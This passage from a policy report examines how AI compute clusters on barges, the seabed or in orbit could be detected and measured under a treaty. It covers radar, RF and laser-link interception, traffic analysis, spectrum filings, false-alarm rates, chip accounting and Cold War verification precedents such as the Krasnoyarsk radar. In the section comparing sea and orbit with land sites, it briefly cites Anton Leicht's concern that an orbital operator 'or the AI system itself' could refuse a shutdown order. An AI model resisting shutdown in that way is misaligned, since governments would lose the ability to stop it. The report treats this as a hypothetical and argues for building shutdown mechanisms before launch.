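Governments already use radio detection to find ships that are not broadcasting on AIS. The Norwegian Coastal Administration notes that military vessels need not use AIS and that other ships' transponders can fail or be switched off. Its NorSat-3 satellite therefore carries an experimental detector for ships' navigation radars. *NorSat-3 Ship Surveillance with a Navigation Radar Detector* (2021), a fact sheet from Norway's defence research institute, FFI, gives the required accuracy as 10 kilometres. According to the US Pacific Fleet, a programme gives India HawkEye 360's data through SeaVision, a ship-tracking system managed by the US Navy, to help India monitor vessels without working transponders.

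These government sources explain what the satellites are for, but the published counts of dark ships come mainly from the companies. Critical Comms' *Space-based RF detection reports hidden vessel activity in disputed waters* gives the French company Unseenlabs' results for the West Philippine Sea. In 31 days, Unseenlabs' satellites made 16,261 detections, 7 per cent of them without AIS. They also followed a Chinese coast guard ship for the roughly 45 minutes its AIS was off.

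Paolo and colleagues' radar survey found a much higher share of untracked activity, at 21 to 30 per cent for transport and energy vessels alone. The regions and dates differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a radar image would still show a ship that had turned off its AIS, its radios and its own radar, which a radio survey would miss.

A radio detection gives a position and a time but no name. Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026), in *Pairing AIS with RF*, tested how well software can match such detections to AIS tracks. Real radio data were not publicly available, so they generated artificial detections from the tracks of cargo ships along the American coast. Following the suppliers' specifications, they spaced the satellite passes three to four hours apart and displaced each position by about a kilometre on average. The best method, a simple rule based on distance and time,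 chose the right ship in 90 per cent of cases where more than one was a possible match. It did better than the more elaborate statistical model that the researchers had designed.

The test excluded ships that averaged less than 5 kilometres an hour, so it does not cover moored platforms. In open water, a stationary platform should be easier to locate than a moving ship because an observer could average repeated detections. With one detection every three hours, an observer would have 100 in about 12 days, enough to reduce a random error of 1 kilometre to about 100 metres. In a busy port, many ships may be transmitting within a kilometre of the platform, and a barge at the quay can connect by fibre, leaving no satellite link to detect.

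### Radio and laser links in orbit

A radio beam from a satellite in low orbit usually covers an area at least tens of kilometres across, and anyone inside it with a suitable antenna can record the signal. Google's design paper for Suncatcher, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), considers radio sufficient for a pilot project's link to the ground, but a full-scale system would eventually need lasers.

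Compute satellites can share links to the ground. In an example by Turyshev, 20 compute satellites of 100 kW each exchange data with the ground through four shared gateway satellites. A satellite with no downlink may therefore still carry many AI chips.

The satellites in a cluster would communicate with each other by laser, which is much harder to intercept than radio because its beam is narrower. A beam spreads by an angle of about 1.22 λ / D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the diameter of the transmitting telescope or dish. For infrared light at 1.55 micrometres and a 10-centimetre telescope, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate an angle of 18.9 microradians, which gives a spot at least 95 metres in radius after 5,000 kilometres. A half-metre dish transmitting at 30 gigahertz would produce a spot about 120 kilometres in radius at the same distance.

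An eavesdropping satellite would have to enter the laser beam between two satellites, because space contains almost nothing that would scatter the light sideways. It could also sit behind the receiving satellite, in the light that misses the receiver. Suncatcher's satellites would fly so close together that the beams between them would be hardly wider than the telescopes, so an eavesdropper would have to fly inside the formation.

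High data rates between neighbouring satellites would be excellent evidence of a compute cluster if anyone could measure them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose links of about 10 Tbit/s each, whereas commercial laser links between satellites carry at most 0.1 Tbit/s. Few uses other than AI would need so much capacity.

A laser pointed at the ground from 600 kilometres overhead makes a spot about 11 metres in radius. Air and dust scatter a little of the light, but a sensor would probably have to be close to the ground station to detect it. The station itself is easier to find because it needs a telescope, usually under a dome, and a fast connection to the land network.

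Because clouds block lasers, an operator needs several ground stations. In Turyshev's example, each of four sites has a 50 per cent chance of clear sky, so at least one is clear 94 per cent of the time if their weather is independent. A satellite with a peak rate of 100 Gbit/s would average about 13 Gbit/s, mainly because it is within view of a station only a fifth of the time. An observer could count the stations' telescopes and estimate the most data they could receive, although a large cluster may need only a small part of that capacity.

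### Does traffic measure computing?

Two examples show how little traffic a large facility may need. Suppose that an operator sends out a new version of a trillion-parameter model once a day. Parameters are the numbers that make up a trained model. At two bytes each they come to 2 terabytes (TB), which requires an average of

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) / 86,400 s ≈ 185 Mbit/s

The second example is a service that produces a million tokens a second. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. At four bytes each, the output is

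10⁶ × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 32 Mbit/s

before any overhead. A good home fibre connection could carry either.

A large compute facility can send little data. Scher and Thiergart cite a test in which 16 H100s running a 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 generated about 1,000 tokens a second. At that rate, generating a million tokens a second would take 16,000 H100s and 16 to 24 MW. Each chip would send only 2 kilobits a second. A Panthalassa Ocean-3 node, with 20 to 30 H100s, would send 40 to 60 kilobits a second, about as much as a dial-up modem. But a smaller model or more efficient software might produce the same million tokens with a tenth of the chips, so traffic alone is a poor guide to a facility's size.

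Packet overhead can use more bandwidth than the text. If the service sends each token as soon as it is ready, in a packet with 100 bytes of addressing and encryption data, the 32 Mbit/s of text becomes 832 Mbit/s of traffic. Someone with access to the link might recognise a chatbot from this steady stream of tiny packets, unless the operator combined many users' packets in one encrypted channel.

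Video needs far more capacity than text. A high-definition stream takes about 5 Mbit/s, so if each of 100,000 chips generated one stream, the facility would send out 500 Gbit/s. The same chips producing text at the Llama rate would send only 200 Mbit/s.

Training data may cause one large transfer and then very little traffic. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* argues that orbital data centres are poorly suited to training large models from scratch, partly because uploading the data would use too much of the link to the ground. It considers uploading finished models more practical, as Zhejiang Lab did in November 2025 when it sent the Qwen3 language model to its Three-Body satellites. Uploading training data is less of a problem for text than for video. Fifteen trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3, come to 60 TB and would take about 10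 hours to upload at 13 Gbit/s. Operators could also avoid the upload by loading the data before launch.

### Training split between sites

Two sites that train one model together have to exchange gradients, the corrections to the model that each site calculates from its share of the data. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a group of 128 H100s training the 405-billion-parameter Llama would send 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds and receive the same amount. That is about 1 Tbit/s in each direction, over a million times the rate the group would need for the text going in and out.

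The traffic between two sites depends mainly on the model's size and how often the sites exchange gradients. A site with many groups of chips could add up their gradients internally and send one combined set, so ten times as many chips would not need ten times the bandwidth. A single pair of submarine fibres could carry 1 Tbit/s. A satellite's laser link to the ground would have difficulty matching that rate, since the fastest that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention, a 2023 NASA demonstration, reached 0.2 Tbit/s.

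Scher and Thiergart estimate that exchanging gradients a hundredth as often and compressing them a hundredfold would cut the traffic from a split training run to 105 Mbit/s. This is a rough extrapolation, because the evidence for infrequent exchanges came mostly from models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and the evidence for compression came from fine-tuning trained models. If the estimate holds, a split training run could produce no more traffic than a text service.

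The table shows these examples for a cluster of 100,000 H100s that draws 150 MW. The last column gives outgoing traffic divided by power, a version of the ratio Turyshev uses to judge which tasks suit orbit.

| Use of the cluster | Outgoing traffic | Bits sent per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Training with a second site, infrequent compressed exchanges | 105 Mbit/s | 0.7 |
| Sending out a trillion-parameter model once a day | 185 Mbit/s | 1.2 |
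| Text, tokens only | 200 Mbit/s | 1.3 |
| Text, one packet per token | 5.2 Gbit/s | 35 |
| Video, one stream per chip | 500 Gbit/s | 3,300 |
| Training with a second site, exchange at every step | 1 Tbit/s | 7,000 |

An observer would estimate a cluster's power use from its traffic by dividing the data rate by the number of bits sent per joule. The number of bits per joule varies by a factor of 10,000 in the table, so the estimate is useless unless the observer already knows what the cluster is doing.

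Changes in traffic over time may be more informative. A chatbot with customers in one region should be busier by day than at night. In Scher and Thiergart's example of infrequent exchanges, the sites would send 8 gigabytes about every ten minutes, which would appear on a 10 Gbit/s link as a regular 6.5-second burst. But the chips can keep computing during the transfer, so the sites could spread it over the full ten minutes and leave no bursts to detect.

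### Spectrum filings

Radio links often appear in public records before anyone builds them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequency use, publishes governments' filings for satellite networks. A filing gives the frequencies, transmitter power, antenna characteristics and planned orbits, including the number of satellites. Governments file because registration gives a network international recognition and protection from interference.

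National regulators can require more information. SpaceX's filings with the FCC, for example, gave its satellites' purpose, mass and area. American licences for fixed ground stations normally give their coordinates, and licences for submarine cables name the owners and landing points.

An ITU filing shows what an operator wants permission to do, but the operator may build far less. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites. The ITU also doesn't ask what processors a satellite carries, so a compute satellite with an ordinary radio link could look like a communications satellite in ITU records.

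A state operator can disclose much less than a company. The ITU's constitution lets governments keep "entire freedom" over military radio installations, although they should avoid causing harmful interference as far as possible. In the United States, federal agencies get their frequencies from a different body than companies do, and many of the agencies' assignments are not public. The ITU's radio rules stop at 3,000 gigahertz, so they do not cover infrared lasers, which operate at much higher frequencies.

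Observers can still compare the filings with the signals they receive. In 2025 Scott Tilley, an amateur in Canada, reported signals from about 170 satellites in Starshield, the network that SpaceX builds for the US government. The satellites were transmitting towards the ground in a band that international rules reserve mainly for signals sent up to satellites. Tilley could identify the satellites and their frequencies without knowing what the signals contained.

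## How small a facility could be found, and with what certainty

No published test shows how often observers would find a hidden compute facility at sea or in orbit, so the best evidence on the smallest detectable size comes from land. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres on land are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. If a state is trying to hide its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power, about 100 times the 10 MW threshold.

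### The classifier behind the 10 MW threshold

The threshold is based on software that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

A change in cooling equipment could explain this result. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. At 1 MW, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers, which are also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

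Four misses are not enough to locate the threshold. The sample contained no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. A classifier that recognised half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in 16. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites it covers. If there were ten, a classifier that missed a quarter of large sites would still get a perfect score about 6 per cent of the time.

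Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI says its searches can miss obscure sites, and that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so they may be able to find smaller sites than open-source researchers can.

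Proposed treaties set limits both above and below the detection threshold. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters above 10¹⁹ operations a second and require a licence above 10¹⁷. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so these limits correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. Satellites could help enforce either ban on land, at least against a builder who was not hiding, but they would be little use for finding unlicensed clusters near the licensing limits.

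A lower limit also gives observers many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These figures exclude the hospitals, factories and cold stores that use similar amounts of power.

### What 10 MW looks like at sea and in orbit

Chips need about as much power on a barge or satellite as on land, so 10,000 H100-equivalents still draw about 10 MW. The rest of the detection threshold for land facilities does not apply, because it depends on cooling equipment that these facilities lack.

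A floating facility can be detected at a smaller size than one on land. At the higher of the two densities used earlier, 5 kilowatts per square metre, a facility at the land threshold of 10 MW would fit on two decks of 50 by 20 metres. The radar survey by Paolo and colleagues detected more than 90 per cent of vessels at least 50 metres long, and more than 70 per cent of those 25 metres long. A hull of 25 by 10 metres could hold 1.25 MW on each deck, an eighth of the land threshold. But radar would show only that a vessel was there, whereas Clymer's classifier distinguished data centres from other buildings.

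On the seabed, 10 MW would need only five of the 2 MW modules that Teague and colleagues assume. A crane vessel placing one a day could finish between two passes of the Sentinel-1 radar satellites. Five modules would be 12 to 13 decibels quieter than the 75 to 100 in their example, reducing the detection range to 0.5 to 9 kilometres by their formula. The smallest detectable seabed cluster is therefore probably well above 10 MW, unless observers are already watching the site or the ships that supply it.

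A 10 MW facility in orbit would need about 83 satellites with the average power of SpaceX's AI1. Radar can track each of them separately, and even Starcloud's 60-kilogram satellite, which carries a single H100, is large enough to track. Radar can therefore detect almost any orbital facility large enough to matter for a treaty. Identifying which satellites carry computers is much harder, because a small computer can share a satellite with other equipment.

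| Facility | Task | Best sign | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating | Detection | Radar echo from a hull that stays in place | Small drifting nodes, gaps in coverage |
| Floating | Identification | Large power supply and warm outfall, with no product leaving | Power ships and industrial barges look similar |
| Floating | Sizing | Generators or substation | Spare capacity, unknown chips |
| Submerged | Detection | Crane and cable ships during installation | Work finished before monitoring began |
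| Submerged | Identification | Sonar image of rows of cylinders | Sensors need access to the territorial sea |
| Submerged | Sizing | Number of modules | Power per module could vary eightfold |
| Orbital | Detection | Rocket exhaust and radar tracks | Matching tracks among a million declared satellites |
| Orbital | Identification | Large panels and radiators without a large antenna | Satellites that combine computing and communications |
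| Orbital | Sizing | Area of solar panels and radiators | Unknown efficiency and temperature, unclear cluster boundaries |

A seabed cluster is the hardest of the three to detect but probably the easiest to identify once someone has a sonar image.

### Why most alarms would be false

A test can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that there are 30,000 objects offshore, close to the 28,000 fixed structures that Paolo and colleagues counted, and that three of them are undeclared clusters. A test flags 95 per cent of clusters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. These rates are hypothetical, but Paolo and colleagues report an accuracy above 98 per cent for the software that sorted structures into oil, wind and other types. The test would produce

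real clusters flagged = 3 × 0.95 ≈ 2.9

false alarms = 29,997 × 0.02 ≈ 600

The chance that a flagged object is a cluster is therefore 2.85 in 603, or about 0.5 per cent.

Observers could apply a second test to the flagged objects and a third to those that remain. If the tests have the same accuracy and their errors are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5. After *k* tests, the odds that an object is a cluster are

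odds = (3 / 29,997) × 47.5^k

The chance rises from 0.5 per cent after one test to 18 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. By then, only about 0.2 false alarms should remain on average. However, requiring more tests also means missing more clusters. Each cluster has an 86 per cent chance of passing all three tests, so the chance of missing at least one of the three clusters is 37 per cent.

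The errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, a desalination plant on a barge may be large, stay in one place, use power steadily and discharge warm water, so it could trigger false alarms in the radar, power and heat tests alike. The table shows what happens if 6 or 60 of the 600 false alarms are lookalikes that pass every test, while errors on the other objects remain independent.

| Tests passed | No lookalikes | 6 lookalikes | 60 lookalikes |
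|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Two | 18% | 13% | 4% |
| Three | 91% | 29% | 4% |

Six lookalikes among 30,000 objects cut the final chance from 91 to 29 per cent. With 60 lookalikes, the third test adds almost nothing, and a fourth of the same kind would not help either.

Observers would do better with evidence whose errors have different causes. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. An employee's report doesn't depend on whether a barge resembles a desalination plant. In the case with 60 lookalikes, adding a fourth test that was as accurate as the others, but whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would raise the chance from 4 to 67 per cent.

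Misses can have a common cause too. If two tests each miss 5 per cent of clusters independently, both will miss only 0.25 per cent of them. But clouds block the view of both optical and thermal satellites, so a platform in a cloudy region could escape both far more often.

### What remains unknown after detection

Observers who have found a compute facility and estimated its power use still have to establish what it does. Scientific simulations, ordinary cloud services and AI all turn electricity into heat, and observers can't reliably tell them apart from outside the hull.

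Training a model and serving its users do produce different patterns of power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, distinguished them in simulated data, but their method needs a meter at the facility, which a state using only national technical means would not have. Even with a meter, power use alone puts only weak limits on how much computing has taken place, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

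Computing capacity also depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site has 1,037 MW of IT power and the capacity of 818,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW and the capacity of 1,112,000 H100s. The Memphis site has 36 per cent more computing capacity with 9 per cent less power. An observer who applied New Carlisle's ratio of capacity to power to Memphis would estimate about 746,000 H100-equivalents, which is a third too low.

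Knowing who owns the chips does not show who is using them, since cloud companies rent them out. Epoch AI acknowledges on its website, as quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much. This uncertainty would matter more under a treaty that restricted particular developers or kinds of work than under one that limited the size of clusters.

### Counting chips

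Observers can also estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster by subtracting the chips they can account for from the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

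These totals are probably in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

A million missing H100-equivalents would fill ten clusters of 100,000, and even that bound is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes estimates built from company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports, without tracking individual chips. Its estimate for Google's own chips ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap of 1.4 million, which is larger than the number supposedly missing.

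The estimate for China also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites research suggesting that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China this way in 2024, though the figure is very uncertain. If most were H100s rather than the older, slower A100s, they could nearly fill a cluster of the size that Teague and colleagues studied.

Chip accounting narrows the search most for states with few chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rented abroad. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take up about 9 per cent of that stock and would be hard to leave out of a declaration unnoticed. The same cluster would be less than 1 per cent of the stock of the five largest American owners, which hold about two-thirds of the world's capacity by one Epoch AI estimate. Accounts of American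 chips would therefore have to be much more precise to reveal it.

A treaty could make the accounts more precise by tracking new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If the tracking worked, observers would only need to search for clusters made from chips sold before the agreement.

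Chip records would also help observers distinguish clusters from lookalikes, since the owner of a desalination barge has no reason to buy 10,000 AI chips. But the records would show who bought the chips more readily than where the chips went, so observers would still need other evidence to connect a missing shipment to a particular platform.

### Sea and orbit compared with sites on land

Teague and colleagues consider underwater data centres a less likely way to evade a treaty than underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings. On land, technicians can repair the equipment, and construction attracts less attention than a fleet of cable and crane ships. They concede that a land site may be easier to detect once it is running, but expect the difficulty of hiding marine construction to outweigh this.

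Their conclusion is a judgement, since they did not measure the chance of detecting either kind of site. It is persuasive for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would need months of work at sea, but less so for one of 10,000, which would fit in five modules. The alternatives on land are also hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say that seismic and acoustic sensors can help to confirm an underground facility, but the sensors have to be near it, so they are of little use for finding one.

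Orbit is an even worse hiding place because other states can detect launches and track satellites. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, accepts this but argues that governments could lose control of data centres they can see. On land, a government can send in troops or cut the electricity. In orbit, it could order the company to stop, but if the company or the AI system itself refused, the government's only option might be to shoot down satellites. Seizing the ground stations would only delay an operator with a backup site. Leicht therefore wants governments to require, before launch, remote oversight and a way to shut down the chips.

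Fewer authorities would also regulate a data centre in orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) notes that such facilities do not currently face the same permitting requirements as those on the ground. National regulators still have considerable power before launch, as SpaceX's need for FCC authorisation shows.

Leicht's argument is strongest for a government trying to control its own companies. The difference is smaller for a rival state, because it would also need consent or force to enter a data centre on another country's territory. The rival's ships could at least reach a platform in international waters, though boarding a foreign vessel there generally requires the consent of the state where it is registered.

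No state owns the space around a satellite, so a rival could send a spacecraft to examine it closely. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) concludes that a limited number of moderately sized platforms could check even very large constellations for nuclear weapons, which the treaty bans from orbit. The platforms would direct radiation at a satellite and measure what comes back. A search for nuclear material would not reveal AI chips, but the result suggests that a large number of satellites does not by itself make close inspection impractical. Stopping the chips would still require the operator's cooperation, a shutdown mechanism installed before launch, or an attack that could scatter debris among other satellites.

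## How arms control treaties have used national technical means

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles by treaty, although the Soviet Union refused to admit American inspectors. They chose limits that they could check with satellites, radars and radio receivers. As missiles became harder to count remotely, the two countries agreed to make each other's monitoring easier and eventually to allow inspections.

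### The bargain of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Article XII of the ABM Treaty (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972) is almost identical to Article V of the Interim Agreement (Aerospace Corporation, *Interim Agreement*, 2021).

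Under both articles, each side uses its national technical means, in keeping with international law, to check the other's compliance. Neither may interfere with the other's means or use deliberate concealment that impedes verification. Because the means must be used in keeping with international law, the articles protect a satellite in orbit or a radar on a state's own soil, but not a spy plane in the other side's airspace. Garwin and Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of explicitly accepting verification by national technical means.

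The ban on concealment had a large exception for existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stressed that it considered Article V important for the fitting out and berthing of submarines. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements also did not specify which activities would impede verification. The parties set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss ambiguous cases, including accidental interference.

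The ABM Treaty made observation easier by restricting where defences could be. Each side could have up to 100 interceptor launchers in each of two areas with a radius of 150 kilometres, reduced to one area in 1974. Launchers were prohibited anywhere else, except for a few at test ranges, so analysts could detect a violation without a complete count. The treaty also banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based defences.

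### Why SALT I counted launchers

The Interim Agreement limited the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes. The United States had 1,054 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618 in service or under construction. The United States could increase its submarine tubes from 656 to 710 only by retiring 54 older ICBM launchers. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 tubes on up to 62 modern submarines.

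Missile silos are large and fixed, so satellites can photograph them during construction. Analysts can also count submarines as they leave the shipyard. Missiles are harder to count because they can be stored indoors, and the number of warheads on each one can't be seen from above. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the United States and the Soviet Union chose to limit launchers, rather than missiles or warheads, partly because of what they could monitor. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* adds that checking warhead numbers would have required on-site inspections, which Moscow refused.

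Missile silos were unusually convenient to limit because they have no civilian use. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts silos with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Counting launchers soon proved a weak limit on warheads, because a silo counted as one launcher whether its missile carried one warhead or ten. A state with 100 single-warhead missiles could therefore reach 1,000 warheads without building another silo. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that both sides remained free to fit multiple warheads to their missiles and to expand their bomber forces.

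Even the size of a silo required careful definition. The parties agreed not to increase silo dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent. If both the diameter and the depth grew by 15 per cent, the volume would increase by

1.15³ − 1 ≈ 52 per cent

which could make room for a much larger missile. SALT II later set a limit of 32 per cent on the increase in volume, equivalent to a 15 per cent increase in diameter with no change in depth.

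Mobile missiles were a bigger problem. The United States wanted to ban mobile ICBMs because they were hard to verify, but the Soviet Union would not agree. The American delegation dropped the proposal and declared, in a statement that did not bind the Soviet Union, that it would consider any deployment of mobile ICBMs inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

### Rules and displays that helped the observer

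SALT II, signed in 1979, limited missiles with multiple warheads through a counting rule, which treats each observable object as a fixed amount of what the treaty limits. Once a party had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The same applied to launchers. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, some Soviet silos held single-warhead missiles but looked like the silos for multiple-warhead missiles, so they all counted towards the stricter limit for multiple-warhead missiles.

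Some bombers carried long-range cruise missiles while others of the same type did not, so SALT II required the two groups to differ in ways that national technical means could observe. For new types, the differences had to be related to the aircraft's function, and a cosmetic change was not enough. The United States gave the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles a curved fairing where the wing met the fuselage, which Soviet satellites could photograph.

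The treaty also dealt with telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a flight test. These help the other side work out how much the missile can carry. If a rocket burns fuel at a rate *r*, its exhaust leaves at speed *v* and its accelerometer reads *a*, the mass still in flight is

m = r v / a

A missile stage burning 100 kilograms of fuel a second, with an exhaust speed of 3,000 metres per second and an acceleration reading of 50 metres per second squared, is pushing 6,000 kilograms. Analysts have to subtract the mass of the empty stage and its remaining fuel to get the payload. SALT II banned coding telemetry when this would impede verification, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it left the testing country to decide which data the other side needed, and the Soviet Union went on coding much of its telemetry.

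SALT II never entered into force, although both governments said they would observe its limits. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. One of the banned missiles, the Soviet SS-20, resembled the SS-25, a mobile ICBM that the treaty allowed. Satellite images could not show which of the two was inside a closed garage.

The INF Treaty used a cooperative measure, an agreed act that makes outside observation easier. Either party could name a base for mobile ICBMs, and within six hours the other had to open the roofs of the base's missile garages and put the missiles outside on their launchers. The missiles had to stay there until 12 hours after the request. The requesting party could therefore time its request so that a satellite would pass over while the missiles were in the open, although cloud could still block the view.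 Each party could make six requests a year for up to three years, or until a treaty on strategic weapons took over, if that came sooner.

The INF Treaty also introduced extensive on-site inspections, with inspectors permanently stationed outside one missile assembly plant in each country. START, signed in 1991, required the parties to broadcast nearly all telemetry uncoded and to exchange recordings of it and the information needed to interpret them. Its inspectors could arrive at short notice and check that a missile carried no more warheads than the database listed.

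| Treaty | What observers counted | Help for the observer |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Silos and submarine tubes | No interference or deliberate concealment |
| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers and bombers, by type | Observable differences, some uncoded telemetry, a simple database |
| INF, 1987 | Banned missiles and launchers, down to zero | Open garages, inspections, monitors outside factories |
| START, 1991 | Launchers and bombers, with a set number of warheads for each type | Displays, telemetry recordings, inspections of warhead numbers |
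| New START, 2010 | Launchers, bombers and the declared warheads on each missile | Unique serial numbers, up to 18 inspections a year |

The exception to this trend was the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited each side to 2,200 deployed warheads but had no verification provisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the treaty did not define the warheads it limited, so each side declared its own number and the other could not confirm it. Better satellites would not have helped, because the parties had not agreed on what to count.

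New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. Much of its verification system had already stopped working. The parties suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. American and Russian satellites can still photograph silos and submarine bases, but New START no longer obliges either government to provide data, accept inspectors or refrain from interfering with the other's satellites.

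### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The best-documented treaty violation that national technical means uncovered was a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar inland could help guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defence.

The Soviet government approved the Abalakovo radar project in September 1979, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). An American satellite detected the radar in July 1983. By comparing the building with similar radars at known stages of construction, American analysts estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) gives the receiver as 86 metres high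 and 95 metres long, with the transmitter 840 metres away.

Such a large structure probably went unnoticed for so long partly because analysts had little reason to search an area 760 kilometres from the nearest border for a type of radar that belonged on the edge of the country. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributes the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night. Cloud did cover the receiver in the first image of the transmitter, but darkness is a less likely cause because the site is at about 58 degrees north, well south of the Arctic Circle, and has some daylight even in midwinter.

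Once analysts had found the radar, they could identify its purpose from its shape. Its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of known Soviet early-warning radars. The radars of Moscow's missile defence leaned at 25 or 30 degrees, and one type of satellite-tracking radar combined four angles from 20 to 80 degrees. The analysts concluded that the new radar was for early warning. The direction it faced supported this, because it filled a gap in Soviet coverage to the north-east. Some American officials argued, more alarmingly, that it could direct a nationwide missile defence.

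The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The parties had agreed to exempt space-tracking radars from a separate limit on large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. The limit applied when the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna area in square metres exceeded 3 million. Podvig gives the transmitter antennas of this family of radars as 30 by 40 metres, so an average power of only 2.5 kilowatts would reach the limit. Podvig accepts that the radar would also have tracked satellites, but argues that it counted as an early-warning radar because it was the same type as two existing ones.

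The Soviet official Vitaly Katayev privately agreed. In a note dated 24 December 1986, published by George Washington University, he wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inward. He added that the Soviet side had repeatedly told the Americans that the radar was for monitoring space.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1979 | Soviet government approves the radar |
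| First half of 1981 | Construction begins, by American estimates |
| July 1983 | American satellite detects it |
| January 1984 | Reagan administration reports Soviet violations to Congress |
| October 1987 | Construction stops |
| July 1988 | Soviet Union offers to dismantle it if the United States keeps to the ABM Treaty for nine or ten more years |
| September 1989 | Mikhail Gorbachev agrees to dismantle it without conditions |
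| 23 October 1989 | Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admits the violation |
| May 1990 | American officials see evidence that dismantling has begun |

The dispute also became public. In April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly published a commercial satellite image that appeared to support the American case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). Later that year the Soviet Union let a US congressional group visit the site and film inside the unfinished buildings. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that when Shevardnadze finally told the Soviet parliament the radar was an open violation, he said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station".

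### From detection to remedy

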